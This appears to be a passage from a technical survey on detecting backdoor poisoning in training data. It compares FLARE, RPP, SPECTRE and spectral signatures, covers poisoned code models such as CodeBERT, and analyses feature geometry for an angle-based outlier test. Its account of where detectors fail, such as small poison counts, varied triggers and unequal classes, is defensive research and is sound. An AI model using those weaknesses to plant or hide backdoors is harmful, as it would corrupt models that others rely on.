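*FLARE* needs neither the amount of poison nor any clean examples as input. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) observed that clean and poisoned examples may separate in different layers, depending on the attack, so their method uses all the hidden layers and processes the whole dataset at once instead of class by class.

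For each image, FLARE records the most unusual activation in every feature map, which is the grid of activations from one filter. It compresses these records into a few dimensions and groups them by density. As the density requirement rises, loose groups break apart and tight ones remain. FLARE divides the data into two clusters and labels the cluster that stays together over the wider range of densities as poison. ROMA's first stage does nearly the opposite, flagging columns with no close neighbours.

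Clean images can also form tight groups, one for each class, especially in the last layers. FLARE drops layers from the end of the network until the larger cluster's stability exceeds a threshold, ξ. In one test, FLARE wrongly flagged 20.15% of clean images without this step and 0.00% with it.

On CIFAR-10, FLARE found more than 95% of the poison in 21 of 22 attacks and 80.5% in the other, and it flagged at most 0.3% of the clean images in any of them. Some of these attacks spread the poison across all ten classes, and on those Activation Clustering found less than 1% of it. On a clean copy of CIFAR-10, FLARE flagged about five images, or 0.01%. FLARE took 180 seconds to run, after 1,365 seconds of training. Against an attack designed to reduce the separation between clean and poisoned features, it found 92.1% of the poison and flagged 1.05% of the clean images.

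However, FLARE's main tests used a great deal of poison. Hou and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set, or 5,000 images, which is about the number of clean images in the target class. In the clean-label test, the attack appears to have altered every image in the target class. The trained network was 84.2% accurate on clean images, compared with 94.2% for a network trained on clean data. Failing on one class in ten would cause a drop of about that size. FLARE may therefore have scored perfectly in that test by recognising an entire class. In another test with five attacks, detection stayed close to 100% down to a poison share of 2%, but that is still 1,000 images, whereas SPECTRE's tests used between 15 and 500.

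FLARE's performance also depends on its threshold, ξ. It performed well for ξ between 0.01 and 0.03, and the default is 0.02. At 0.04, it flagged 33.9% of the clean images in the clean-label test, and at 0.05, it flagged 40.7% in another test. A defender would notice that a third of her dataset had disappeared, but she would have no known poisoned examples to use for recalibrating ξ. FLARE therefore does not need γ or r, but it is not parameter-free in the sense that ROMA is.

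### Newer attacks and unequal classes

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the widest recent comparison, testing 12 existing detectors and its own against ten attacks. Each attack was made strong enough to work on more than 90% of triggered images, so the attacks have similar strength but not necessarily equal amounts of poison.

Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP) adds random noise to an image several times and measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change, without examining features. A trigger tends to force the same prediction despite the noise, so a small change suggests that the image is poisoned. RPP uses 100 images known to be clean to set its cut-off, choosing a value that about 5% of them fall below.

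The table shows the share of poison found and, in parentheses, the share of clean images wrongly flagged. BadNets is a simple attack with a visible patch, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack. The last two columns are for CIFAR-10 training sets in which the target class is 2 or 200 times as large as each of the other nine. TED is a detector that follows an input's activations from layer to layer.

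| Detector | BadNets, equal classes | Narcissus, equal classes | BadNets, ratio 2 | BadNets, ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% (5.6%) | 12.1% (8.5%) | 55.6% (1.2%) | 0.1% (0.0%) |
| Activation Clustering | 97.8% (2.8%) | 9.3% (26.7%) | 56.1% (16.1%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| TED | 100.0% (2.9%) | 91.7% (10.5%) | 96.2% (4.8%) | 46.7% (12.6%) |
| RPP | 98.5% (5.9%) | 96.1% (19.6%) | 96.7% (3.2%) | 83.3% (14.3%) |

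Against Narcissus, spectral signatures did little better than deleting images at random, and Activation Clustering did worse, flagging a larger share of clean images than of poisoned ones. Both methods also became much less effective against BadNets when the target class was only twice as large as the others. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the methods' reliance on statistics of whole classes, which large classes dominate. Unequal classes also make attacks easier. On handwritten digits with one large class and nine small ones, poisoning 0.3% of the training set produced a backdoor that worked more than 95% of the time.

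RPP works better but requires clean examples, which the defender here does not have. With 100 clean images and a 5% setting, the theorem limits its false-positive rate to about 6%, but in the tests with equal classes, the rate was higher than that for seven of the ten attacks.

Published results for the same detector and attack can differ widely. On CIFAR-10, Activation Clustering found 96.4% of the poison from Blend, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, in tests by Lin and colleagues, but 0% in tests by Hou and colleagues. The amount of poison may be one reason, because a rule that flags the smaller cluster can pick the wrong one when the target class contains about as many poisoned images as clean ones. Detection rates are therefore hard to interpret without the poison fraction and the settings used.

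Neither comparison includes SPECTRE, and Hou and colleagues did not test FLARE on Narcissus, the attack that defeated the older detectors. There is therefore no result here against Narcissus for SPECTRE or FLARE, the two strongest detectors that work on features without clean data.

### Language models fine-tuned on code

Spectral signatures have also become a common defence for language models that work with code. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether the usual settings work well. They fine-tuned CodeBERT to summarise Python functions in one sentence and poisoned between 1% and 10% of the examples. Without a defence, every attack worked 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the examples were poisoned.

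In this field, researchers usually score examples along the top 10 singular vectors instead of one, and delete 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. Le and colleagues compared this with 28 settings that differed in the number of vectors k, the model that supplies the features, and the share of data deleted. The table gives the backdoor's success rate after clean-up and retraining, first with the usual settings and then with the best ones. The trigger was identical in every example (fixed), varied at random (grammatical), or fitted to the surrounding code (adaptive).

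| Trigger | 1% poison: usual / best | 5% poison: usual / best | 10% poison: usual / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0% / 0% | 98.3% / 28.1% | 100% / 42.1% |
| Grammatical | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4.3% | 100% / 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39.0% / 13.7% |

Better settings reduced the backdoor's success in five of the nine cases, by an average of 50 percentage points. Le and colleagues count six cases and an average of 42 points, apparently because they include one in which the success rate was 0% with both settings. The usual settings worked perfectly at 1% poison and mostly failed at 10%, whereas on CIFAR-10 images, spectral signatures failed when there was too little poison.

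Le and colleagues found the best settings by retraining after each clean-up and measuring how often the backdoor still worked, which a defender cannot do without knowing the trigger. The best k also seems to depend on the unknown poison fraction. At 1% poison, the backdoor worked 10.8% of the time on average when k was 10 or more, and 97.8% of the time when k was 3 or less. At 5% and 10%, small values of k did slightly better, but the differences are within the margin of error. A defender who suspects a small amount of poison therefore has good reason to use a large k, but the evidence for using a small k against larger amounts is weak.

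They also looked for a way to judge a clean-up that takes less computation than retraining. The share of poison removed was a poor guide, with a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the defence's actual success. The share of the remaining data that is clean was better, with a correlation of 0.76. Researchers who planted the poison themselves can use both measures, but a defender can't compute either.

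A smaller test used a more recent model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, with a poison rate of 1%. Raising k from 10 to 50 reduced the backdoor's success rate from 25% to 12.5% for adaptive triggers and from 100% to 50% for grammatical ones. For fixed triggers, the success rate stayed at 100%, although less than 0.1% of the remaining data was poisoned. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that attack success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share.

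### Estimating the amount of poison

The table lists what a defender must supply for each detector.

| Detector | Amount of poison | Clean examples | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Upper bound on the count | None | For code models, k |
| Activation Clustering | Bound on the fraction, or a cluster-quality threshold | None | Number of dimensions kept |
| SPECTRE | Ratio ε | None | α, fixed at 4; k is automatic |
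| FLARE | None | None | ξ and a search depth |
| RPP | None | About 100 | Noise level and error rate |

FLARE doesn't need to be told how many images are poisoned, and the size of its suspicious cluster estimates that number. The estimate was usually close in the tests above, and the defender could pass it to SPECTRE as ε. However, if FLARE missed a small attack, the estimate would be near zero and SPECTRE would delete almost nothing.

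RPP's output is much less useful as an estimate of how many images are poisoned. Suppose 50 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, and RPP performs as it did against BadNets with equal classes. It would flag about 49 of the poisoned images along with 2,950 clean ones. The defender could subtract the 5% of clean images she expects RPP to flag, but the actual rate ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% across the ten attacks, so her estimate could be off by thousands of images.

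For code models, the results of Le and colleagues suggest another approach. They graded summaries with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a text matches a reference, and tested each poisoned model on clean data and on data with the same share of poison as the training set. They note that the gap between the two scores distinguishes low poison rates from high ones, and it can do more than that. A backdoored model reproduces the attacker's sentence exactly, so each poisoned test example scores 100. If C is the score on clean data and P the score on poisoned data, then P is roughly (1−γ)C + 100γ, which gives

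γ ≈ (P − C)/(100 − C).

For fixed triggers at 10% poison, C was 17.55 and P was 26.08, which gives an estimate of 10.3%. At 1% poison, C was 18.69 and P was 19.50, which gives 1.0%. For adaptive triggers at 10% poison, the estimate is 8.8%.

A defender could obtain P by holding back part of the suspect dataset, but she would need a trusted test set to obtain C. The calculation also depends on all the poisoned examples sharing one output sentence. If they do, she could instead count how often each sentence appears among the training summaries. A sentence that accounts for 1% of them would stand out without any statistics on features.

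## Do the deep features of clean data lie near one low-dimensional subspace?

The deep features of clean data lie only loosely near one low-dimensional subspace. The clean features of one class usually share a large average, and their remaining variance declines gradually over hundreds of directions with no clear cutoff. Preprocessing can correct some departures from the column-outlier model, but others leave the subspace dimension r ill-defined. Most published measurements also pool all classes or all words, while the defender examines one class at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about her matrix.

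### A large shared mean

The column-outlier model assumes that the subspace passes through the origin, and ROMA assumes that unrelated columns are typically at 90° to each other. Features whose mean is far from zero violate both assumptions. Researchers call such features anisotropic because they occupy a narrow cone.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures the effect in the language models GPT-2 and Gemma-2. It averages each token's representations over its contexts, then divides the typical distance of these averages from their centre by the centre's distance from the origin. In GPT-2, this ratio is about 0.8 in early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last. In Gemma-2, it starts above 1.0 and settles at 0.6–0.7. If the deviations from the centre point in unrelated directions, a ratio ρ gives a cosine of 1/(1+ρ²)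 between two tokens' averages. They would then be about 52° apart at a ratio of 0.8 and 23° apart at 0.3.

The cone already appears in the input embeddings. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports that the average cosine between two tokens' input embeddings is 0.12 for T5-large and 0.32 for RoBERTa-large.

To get one column per document, a defender might average the document's token representations, which narrows the cone further. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each token as a shared vector plus independent noise. Under this model, if two tokens have a cosine of 0.5, two averages over 10 tokens have a cosine of 0.91, and two averages over 100 tokens have a cosine of 0.99. Long documents would therefore look like inliers and short ones would look isolated, whatever they contained.

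*Lost in State Space* (2026) cites a typical cosine of 0.99, or an angle of 8°, for averaged embeddings from BERT, a transformer. It reports 0.9999, or 0.8°, for the raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a state-space model. But *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) finds transformers more anisotropic than state-space models, so the choice of activations within a model may matter as much as its architecture.

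In image networks, small angles have a simpler explanation. Many layers end in a ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero, so the angle between two columns cannot exceed 90°, as with pixels. If the activations were independent normal variables before the ReLU, two columns would typically be 71° apart. That is well below ROMA's threshold of 83.9° for a CIFAR-10 class, so every column would have neighbours and the test would flag nothing.

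The defender can mostly fix this by subtracting the average column. With 250 poisoned and 5,000 clean images, the poison shifts that average by 4.8% of the distance between the clean and poisoned averages. If that distance equals the typical length of a centred clean column, the shift adds about 0.002 to the cosine between two clean columns.

Anisotropy, where features occupy a narrow cone, isn't evidence of high dimension either. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) notes that some earlier conclusions about it relied on fragile measures, and that anisotropy may reflect a useful reduction in dimension.

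### Coordinates that dominate the angles

In some models, a few of the D features have far larger values than the rest and can almost entirely determine the angle between two columns. Suppose two columns of 1,536 features have the same value M in one feature, while their other values are independent with typical size 1. Their cosine is about M²/(M² + 1,535), which is 0.5 for M = 39 and 0.99 for M = 390.

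Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In Qwen's middle layer, a single principal component accounts for more than 90% of the variance. Centring alone would not remove this component, because PCA already subtracts the mean before computing it. A coordinate that is very large in some columns and ordinary in others still varies widely after the subtraction.

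*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that such values often belong to tokens at the start of a text or to tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. In layer outputs, they persist from shallow to middle layers and shrink in the final ones. But *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes other coordinates in the last layer that take extreme values for most inputs and help the model predict frequent words.

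*Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) reports a similar pattern in vision encoders such as CLIP. Ordinary tokens from different images have low cosine similarity, but a few outlier tokens resemble one another because they have large values in the same coordinates.

One remedy is to set the dominant coordinate to zero before computing cosines. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) does this for Gemma-3 models, where such coordinates greatly inflated the similarity between the directions that represent negation in different languages. The defender would need a rule for which coordinates to remove, so the angle test would no longer be parameter-free. She could instead rescale every feature to the same variance, but that also magnifies features that carry mostly noise.

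### Variance that fades without a gap

If clean features lay in an r-dimensional subspace with a little noise, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix would drop sharply after the r-th. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) looked for such a drop in image classifiers and found none. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, they needed about 200 principal components to cover 90% of the variance. This figure appears to be for single ImageNet classes of about 500 images each, which would make it especially relevant to the defender.

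Later measurements on language models show the same gradual decline. Li and Subramani collected the representations of nouns, verbs and adjectives in English sentences and counted the principal components needed for a given share of the variance.

| Model | Features | Components for 50%: first / middle / last layer | Components for 90%: first / middle / last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 768 | 123 / 100 / 88 | 461 / 451 / 446 |
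| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 373 / 240 / 35 | 1,722 / 2,051 / 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 404 / 310 / 41 | 1,772 / 2,279 / 1,550 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 391 / 1 / 96 | 1,952 / 1 / 1,925 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 184 / 1 / 9 | 835 / 1 / 452 |
| GPT-2-Small | 768 | 37 / 1 / 1 | 402 / 1 / 3 |

The entries of 1 in the table are due to dominant coordinates. In the other entries, r depends almost entirely on the share of variance the defender chooses to keep. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, r is 35 if she keeps half the variance and treats the rest as noise, and 1,119 if she keeps 90%. Coherence Pursuit's guarantee requires r to be below 64 for this number of features, so only the first choice could satisfy it, and the noise would then have as much variance as the signal.

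The effective dimension describes such a spectrum without a cut-off. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the rank when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Otherwise it is lower than the rank, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains. If the i-th of 4,096 eigenvalues is proportional to 1/i, the effective dimension is 48, but covering 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance takes 48, 284 and 1,683 directions.

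The effective dimension matters for the angle test because, for centred columns of similar length, the squared cosine between two columns averages about one over the effective dimension, just as it averages 1/r for columns spread evenly over r dimensions. A long tail of weak directions therefore harms methods that fit a subspace much more than it harms ROMA. If k directions hold a share s of the variance, the effective dimension is at most k/s². For the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective dimension is therefore at most 140, although capturing 90% of the variance takes 1,119 directions.

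The evidence on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process each patch as a token, is mixed. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that patch features from DINOv2-B, a widely used image encoder, need 563 of their 768 directions for 90% of the variance. But *DINO-Tok* (2025) reports that a few principal directions hold most of the variance in DINO features, and that the leading ones stay stable across 1,300 varied images of rulers. Normalisation may explain part of the difference, because the DINOv2-B figure is for normalised features and normalising can spread the variance more evenly. That figure is also for all ImageNet classes pooled together.

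If a defender measures her own classes, a small sample tends to make the effective dimension look too low. Data with 4,096 features that varied equally in every direction would have an effective dimension of 4,096, but 5,000 examples would give an estimate of about 2,250. With a class of 500 images, the estimate can't exceed 499.

### Curved surfaces

Papers that describe deep features as low-dimensional often mean that their intrinsic dimension is low, not that they lie near a low-dimensional subspace. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within the set, which may be curved. For example, a set of pictures might each show a single bright pixel in one of 100 positions in a row. One number describes each picture, so the intrinsic dimension is in effect 1. But pictures with the pixel in different places are perpendicular to one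 another, so together they span 100 dimensions.

Ansuini and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN, which divides each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. For points spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 for a curve and 1.04 for an 18-dimensional surface. The estimate for VGG-16's last hidden layer was about 18, while PCA needed about 200 components. For normally distributed data that they generated with the same covariance, the estimate was about a hundred times as large, so the real features probably lie on a curved surface.

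The gap between intrinsic dimension and PCA dimension is even wider in language models. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, fed 17-word sequences to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia models. The intrinsic dimension was around 10, but capturing 99% of the variance took around 1,000 principal components. The PCA count grew in proportion to layer width, while the intrinsic dimension hardly changed. Other estimates of intrinsic dimension are similarly low. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of 19–22 across six models, and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a range of 5–38.

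*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) casts doubt on the intrinsic dimension estimates, but not on the PCA counts. Schulte and Rügamer prove that a Lipschitz layer, which stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, cannot increase the intrinsic dimension. Nearly every standard layer is Lipschitz, yet the usual estimates rise through the early layers, both in language models and in single ImageNet classes passed through ResNet-34. The estimates therefore don't track the true dimension, even in relative terms, and they severely underestimate high dimensions.

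For methods that fit a flat subspace, the PCA count matters and a low intrinsic dimension doesn't help. ROMA can tolerate curvature better because a clean column passes if it has a single close neighbour. But TwoNN uses only the ratio of two distances, so even with an accurate intrinsic dimension estimate of 18, the defender couldn't tell whether the nearest neighbour was 10° or 80° away.

### Subgroups within a class

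A class can also contain several kinds of image. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. In the last layer, each merged class consisted of two clusters that matched the original classes. They separated the clusters without using the original labels and trained a linear classifier on the result. It reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test, about the same as ordinary training. The clusters remained after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

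The experiment shows that a network can preserve subgroups within a class, but it doesn't show how common such subgroups are, because airplanes and dogs differ more than the subgroups in an ordinary class. Where such subgroups exist, the clean data lie near a union of subspaces, and a method that fits one subspace may treat the smaller group as outliers. If 4,500 clean columns lie in one 10-dimensional subspace and 500 in another, a defender who sets r = 10 would probably flag all 500.

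ROMA's first stage doesn't require clean data to lie near a single subspace, but ROMA_N's second stage is more vulnerable when the data don't. Suppose there are also 250 poisoned columns, and that angles are below the threshold within each of the three groups and above it between them. Each column in the large clean group then has 750 columns beyond the threshold, compared with 4,750 for each column in the small clean group and 5,000 for each poisoned column. ROMA_N would group the small clean group with the poison and flag 500 clean images along with the 250 poisoned ones.

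### Heavy tails in the low-variance directions

Directions with little variance may still contain extreme values. Hayase and colleagues believe that when SPECTRE keeps too many principal directions, heavy tails (many more extreme values than a normal distribution has) distort its covariance estimate. They infer this from SPECTRE's failures and do not report measuring the tails separately.

Among 5,000 normally distributed values, on average 0.3 lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, compared with about 31 under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example of heavy tails. If the features followed this t-distribution in 100 independent directions, 46% of clean columns would be extreme in at least one direction, compared with 0.6% for normal data.

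Heavy tails therefore break the step that separates structure from well-behaved noise. They matter most after whitening, which magnifies the weak directions. On unwhitened features, angles hardly depend on these directions, so ROMA should be less sensitive to their tails. But SPECTRE's tests suggest that poison often differs from clean data in these same directions, so ROMA would also be less sensitive to that difference.

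### Neural collapse

The best evidence for the column-outlier model comes from neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. When training continues after a classifier has reached zero training error, the last-layer features of each class shrink towards their average. The class averages also move equally far apart. A common measure of the shrinkage is

NC₁ = tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C,

where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse and C is the number of classes. NC₁ approaches zero as the classes collapse.

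If the collapse were complete, all clean columns of a class would be identical, and the uncentred matrix would fit the model perfectly with r = 1. But the poisoned examples carry the same label, so complete collapse would move them to that point too and make them undetectable.

Real networks seem to stop short of complete neural collapse. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) compared backdoored networks with clean ones and found that every backdoored network had collapsed less on at least one measure. This suggests that triggers interfere with collapse, but it doesn't locate the poisoned examples. Granziol's plots show poisoned images moving towards the target class inside the network. In a plot of the pixels, the same images were indistinguishable from clean images of their original class.

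Yang and colleagues found subgroups that survived even when NC₁ was close to zero, so poison might also survive as a subgroup. The comparison is imperfect because their subgroups were equal in size and shared no trigger. To find such a subgroup, the defender would have to subtract the class average and examine the small differences that remain. Subtracting the average removes the only direction that collapse guarantees, and scaling the columns to length 1 then magnifies whatever is left. A collapsed class may therefore not be low-dimensional for the centred angle test.

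Collapse also depends on the architecture. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026), a standard vision transformer, ViT-B, reached 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its last-layer tokens did not form clearly separated classes. Images of the same class differed from one another much more than the class averages did. Changing how the attention heads combine tokens produced clear clusters and raised accuracy slightly. These measurements cover all of an image's tokens, and a separate summary token might be more collapsed.

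*Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (Kapil and Upla, 2026) measured the summary token in a smaller vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The token's variance spread over more directions as training progressed, and by the end it had the highest effective dimension in the network. This result is compatible with each class becoming more compact, because the paper pooled all the classes. If 100 classes had collapsed to equally separated points, the pooled data would vary equally in 99 directions, even though each class had no variance.

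### Choosing a layer and a training stage

The defender wants clean columns to lie close together and poisoned ones to lie apart from them, and these aims can conflict. Raw pixels fit the model fairly well. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) shows that, in common image datasets, a small share of the singular values accounts for most of the squared length of each class's pixel matrix, though part of this concentration may come from the average image. But Tran and colleagues found the poison's signal too weak at the pixel level.

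In later layers, the trigger has more influence and the clean data are often more concentrated. In Llama-3.1-8B, capturing half the variance takes 373 directions in the first layer and 35 in the last. But a shared label also pulls poisoned and clean examples together most strongly in a classifier's last layer. Hayase and colleagues take SPECTRE's features from a middle layer, although in some language models the problem of dominant coordinates is most severe there.

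Stopping training early might help against some attacks. Yang and colleagues found that features cluster first by image content and only later by label. At the earlier stage, trucks labelled "deer" might still have features like those of other trucks and stand out from the real deer. This would not help detect a clean-label attack, since its images already show the target class. The network may also not have learned the trigger by then.

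The defender can compare candidate layers without knowing which examples are poisoned. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) computes the effective dimension of each class in a network's second-to-last layer, and *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) uses a related measure of within-class variation for CLIP and DINOv2 features. She could compute such measures at several layers and training stages. If only one class is poisoned, she could use the other classes to see how clean classes behave in her network.

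## What would the angle test do on one class of deep features?

On one class of CIFAR-10 features, ROMA would probably flag nothing if the defender uses the features as they are or only subtracts their average. If she whitens them, ROMA would flag nearly every clean image and could keep the poison. These predictions come from calculations, since nobody appears to have published a trial of ROMA on poisoned deep features.

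### The cutoff

The example has N = 5,000 images and D = 4,096 features, the sizes in Hayase and colleagues' tests. C_N is then 6.84 and ζ is 83.9°, so ROMA flags a column only if its absolute cosine with every other column is below 0.107. Adding a few hundred poisoned images hardly changes this cutoff. With 512 features, it would be 0.30.

Menon and Kalyani's condition for keeping a sizable share of the clean columns holds for r up to about 58 with 4,096 features and 9 with 512. As in the earlier examples, this is stricter than necessary. If the clean columns were evenly spread over r dimensions, the formula for independent angles predicts that ROMA would lose less than 1% of them for r up to about 950 with 4,096 features and about 120 with 512. The defender therefore has little reason to worry about losing clean data at this cutoff, but the cutoff also lets the poison through.

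### What Tran and colleagues measured

Tran and colleagues published a few statistics on the features of two poisoned classes, which make the calculation more concrete. They labelled marked planes as birds in one experiment and marked cars as cats in the other.

| Columns | Length of the average column | Shift caused by the poison | First singular value | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
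| Birds | 78.8 | – | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 78.9 | 6.2 | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats | 89.4 | – | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 89.7 | 7.3 | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

These two backdoors failed with 250 poisoned images but worked with 500, so the poison probably made up one eleventh of the columns. If so, the shift is one eleventh of the distance between the clean and poisoned averages. That distance comes to 68 for the birds and 81 for the cats.

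The shift barely changes the length of the average, so it must be almost perpendicular to the average. So a poisoned plane seems, on average, to have all the features that birds share, plus a perpendicular component nearly as long. The angle between the clean and poisoned averages is about 41° for the birds and 42° for the cats.

The paper's text attributes the singular values to the centred feature matrix, but the table's caption attributes them to the covariance matrix. The text is more plausible. If the caption were right, the first three directions alone would give the cat features a typical length of about 104, whereas Hayase and colleagues' plot for deer, from a very similar network, extends only to about 100.

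Under the text's reading, the table also limits the effective dimension of the clean features. If a typical bird column has length 100 or less, the total variance is at most 100² − 78.8², or about 3,800. The first three directions have variances of 285, 249 and 187, so the effective dimension is at most 3,800² divided by the sum of the squares of these variances, or about 81. For the cats, the limit is 44. These limits are sensitive to the assumed length, and at a typical length of 120 the limit for the birds would be about 380.

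### Raw features

Suppose again that no bird column is much longer than 100. After ROMA scales every column to length 1, the average of the columns has a length of at least 0.79. The average cosine between two columns is the square of that length, so it is at least 0.62, about six times the cutoff. For the cats, the average cosine would be at least 0.80.

ROMA would flag a bird only if its cosine with every other column were below 0.107, and no photograph in the class is likely to be that different from the rest. ROMA wouldn't flag the poisoned planes either, because they share the birds' average. ROMA_N's second stage wouldn't help, because nearly all its counts would be zero.

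### Raw features with an adjusted threshold

For real data, Menon and Kalyani adjust the threshold by replacing 90° with the average angle between columns. For the birds, an average cosine of 0.62 corresponds to about 52°, so the threshold falls to about 46°. With this threshold, ROMA flags a column if its cosine with every other column is below 0.70.

A typical clean bird still passes easily. If the centred features have an effective dimension of 50, about 7% of clean pairs have a cosine above 0.70, which gives each bird more than 300 neighbours. An unusual bird, with an average cosine of 0.5 or less to the others, might have no neighbours.

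The adjusted test is less likely to delete the poisoned planes than the unusual birds. If the poisoned planes vary as much around their own average as the birds do around theirs, the cosine between two poisoned planes is typically about 0.74, so most of them have hundreds of close neighbours. The test would therefore delete the oddest clean images first, which would slightly raise the poisoned share of the class.

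### Centred features

Subtracting the average column removes what all the birds share. The average angle is then close to 90°, and the adjusted and original thresholds are nearly the same.

With an effective dimension of 50, the typical cosine between two clean columns is 1/√50, or 0.14, which is above the cutoff of 0.107. About 45% of clean pairs exceed the cutoff, so a typical bird image has more than 2,000 neighbours. It needs only one to avoid being flagged, so ROMA again flags almost nothing.

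The 500 poisoned planes have centred cosines of about 0.5 with one another, so they would pass the angle test even if no bird resembled them. ROMA could also miss a single poisoned plane with no others to cluster with. Its centred column would consist of the perpendicular component, which no bird shares, and ordinary variation, which many birds share. ROMA would be likely to flag it only if ordinary variation made up less than about 4% of the column's squared length. In Tran and colleagues' bird experiment, that share could be as high as 45%.

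The second stage is also unreliable here. With 5,000 clean columns and 250 poisoned ones, Menon and Kalyani's condition for it holds only for r up to 37, below the 50 assumed here.

### Whitened features

If the defender projects the features onto k = 60 principal directions and whitens them, the clean columns fill the whole 60-dimensional space, leaving no low-dimensional subspace for ROMA to use.

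The number of features in the threshold formula is now 60, so ζ falls to 38.5°, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.78. If the clean columns point in random directions, a typical one has a cosine of only about 0.47 with its nearest neighbour. ROMA would therefore flag almost all 5,000 clean images. It would keep any poisoned images that lie within 38.5° of one another, so a defender who trained on the images it kept would be training almost entirely on poison.

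### Reading the test in reverse

The same threshold becomes useful if the defender reverses the rule and flags both columns in any pair closer than ζ. Menon and Kalyani chose ζ so that randomly oriented columns almost never come that close, and after whitening, the clean columns are the ones with random orientations. A close pair is therefore evidence that something other than chance, such as a shared trigger, has aligned the two images.

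In a clean class that fits this description, the reversed test would flag nothing. With 5,000 columns and k = 60, the normal approximation behind ζ gives a one in 10,000 chance that any clean pair exceeds the cutoff, but the exact distribution of angles gives about one in 800,000. The defender could therefore lower the cutoff to 0.74 and keep the chance of a false alarm at one in 10,000.

The table shows how the cutoff depends on k. The last column gives the distance between the clean and poisoned averages, in standard deviations of the clean data, at which a typical poisoned pair reaches the exact cutoff. It assumes that the poisoned columns vary as much as the clean ones.

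| k | Cutoff from ROMA's formula | Exact cutoff for the same risk | Closest clean pair, typically | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None (ζ is negative) | 0.96 | 0.89 | 22 |
| 60 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 13 |

Distances of this size seem possible. Hayase and colleagues plotted whitened features for 125 poisoned images with three triggers, and the values along the top direction reach roughly 15 standard deviations.

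The reversed test can catch poison that doesn't form one tight cluster after whitening, because each poisoned column needs only one close neighbour. Suppose the poisoned columns spread evenly over 10 directions and have little length outside them. With 500 poisoned columns, a typical one has a cosine of about 0.83 with its nearest neighbour, which is high enough for the test to flag it. With 62, the cosine is about 0.73, and the test would miss most of them. The test is therefore likely to be weakest when the attacker uses few images and varies the trigger.

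Activation Clustering and FLARE already treat close groups as suspect. The reversed angle test would add a cutoff derived from N and k alone, which flags nothing in a clean class if the test's assumptions hold.

### When the reversed test would fail

The clean columns must be close to spherical, with no preferred directions and few extreme values. Heavy tails break this condition because two clean images with extreme values along the same direction have a high cosine. A rough calculation suggests that the test would flag 20 to 30 clean columns if each of the 60 whitened directions followed a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Subgroups of very similar images would also cause false alarms.

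The class must also contain no near-duplicates, but CIFAR-10 has many. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.3% of test images had a near-duplicate in the training set, by searching for nearest neighbours in a convolutional network's features and inspecting them by eye. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) counted any pair showing the same object in the same pose and found about 8%.

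If near-duplicates are equally common within the training set, 165 to 400 images in a class of 5,000 have one. Whitening magnifies small differences, so some of these pairs might fall below the cutoff. But if most exceeded it, the reversed test would flag as many as 4,000 images across the ten classes, even without poison. The defender could remove near-duplicates first but would need a rule for what counts as one.

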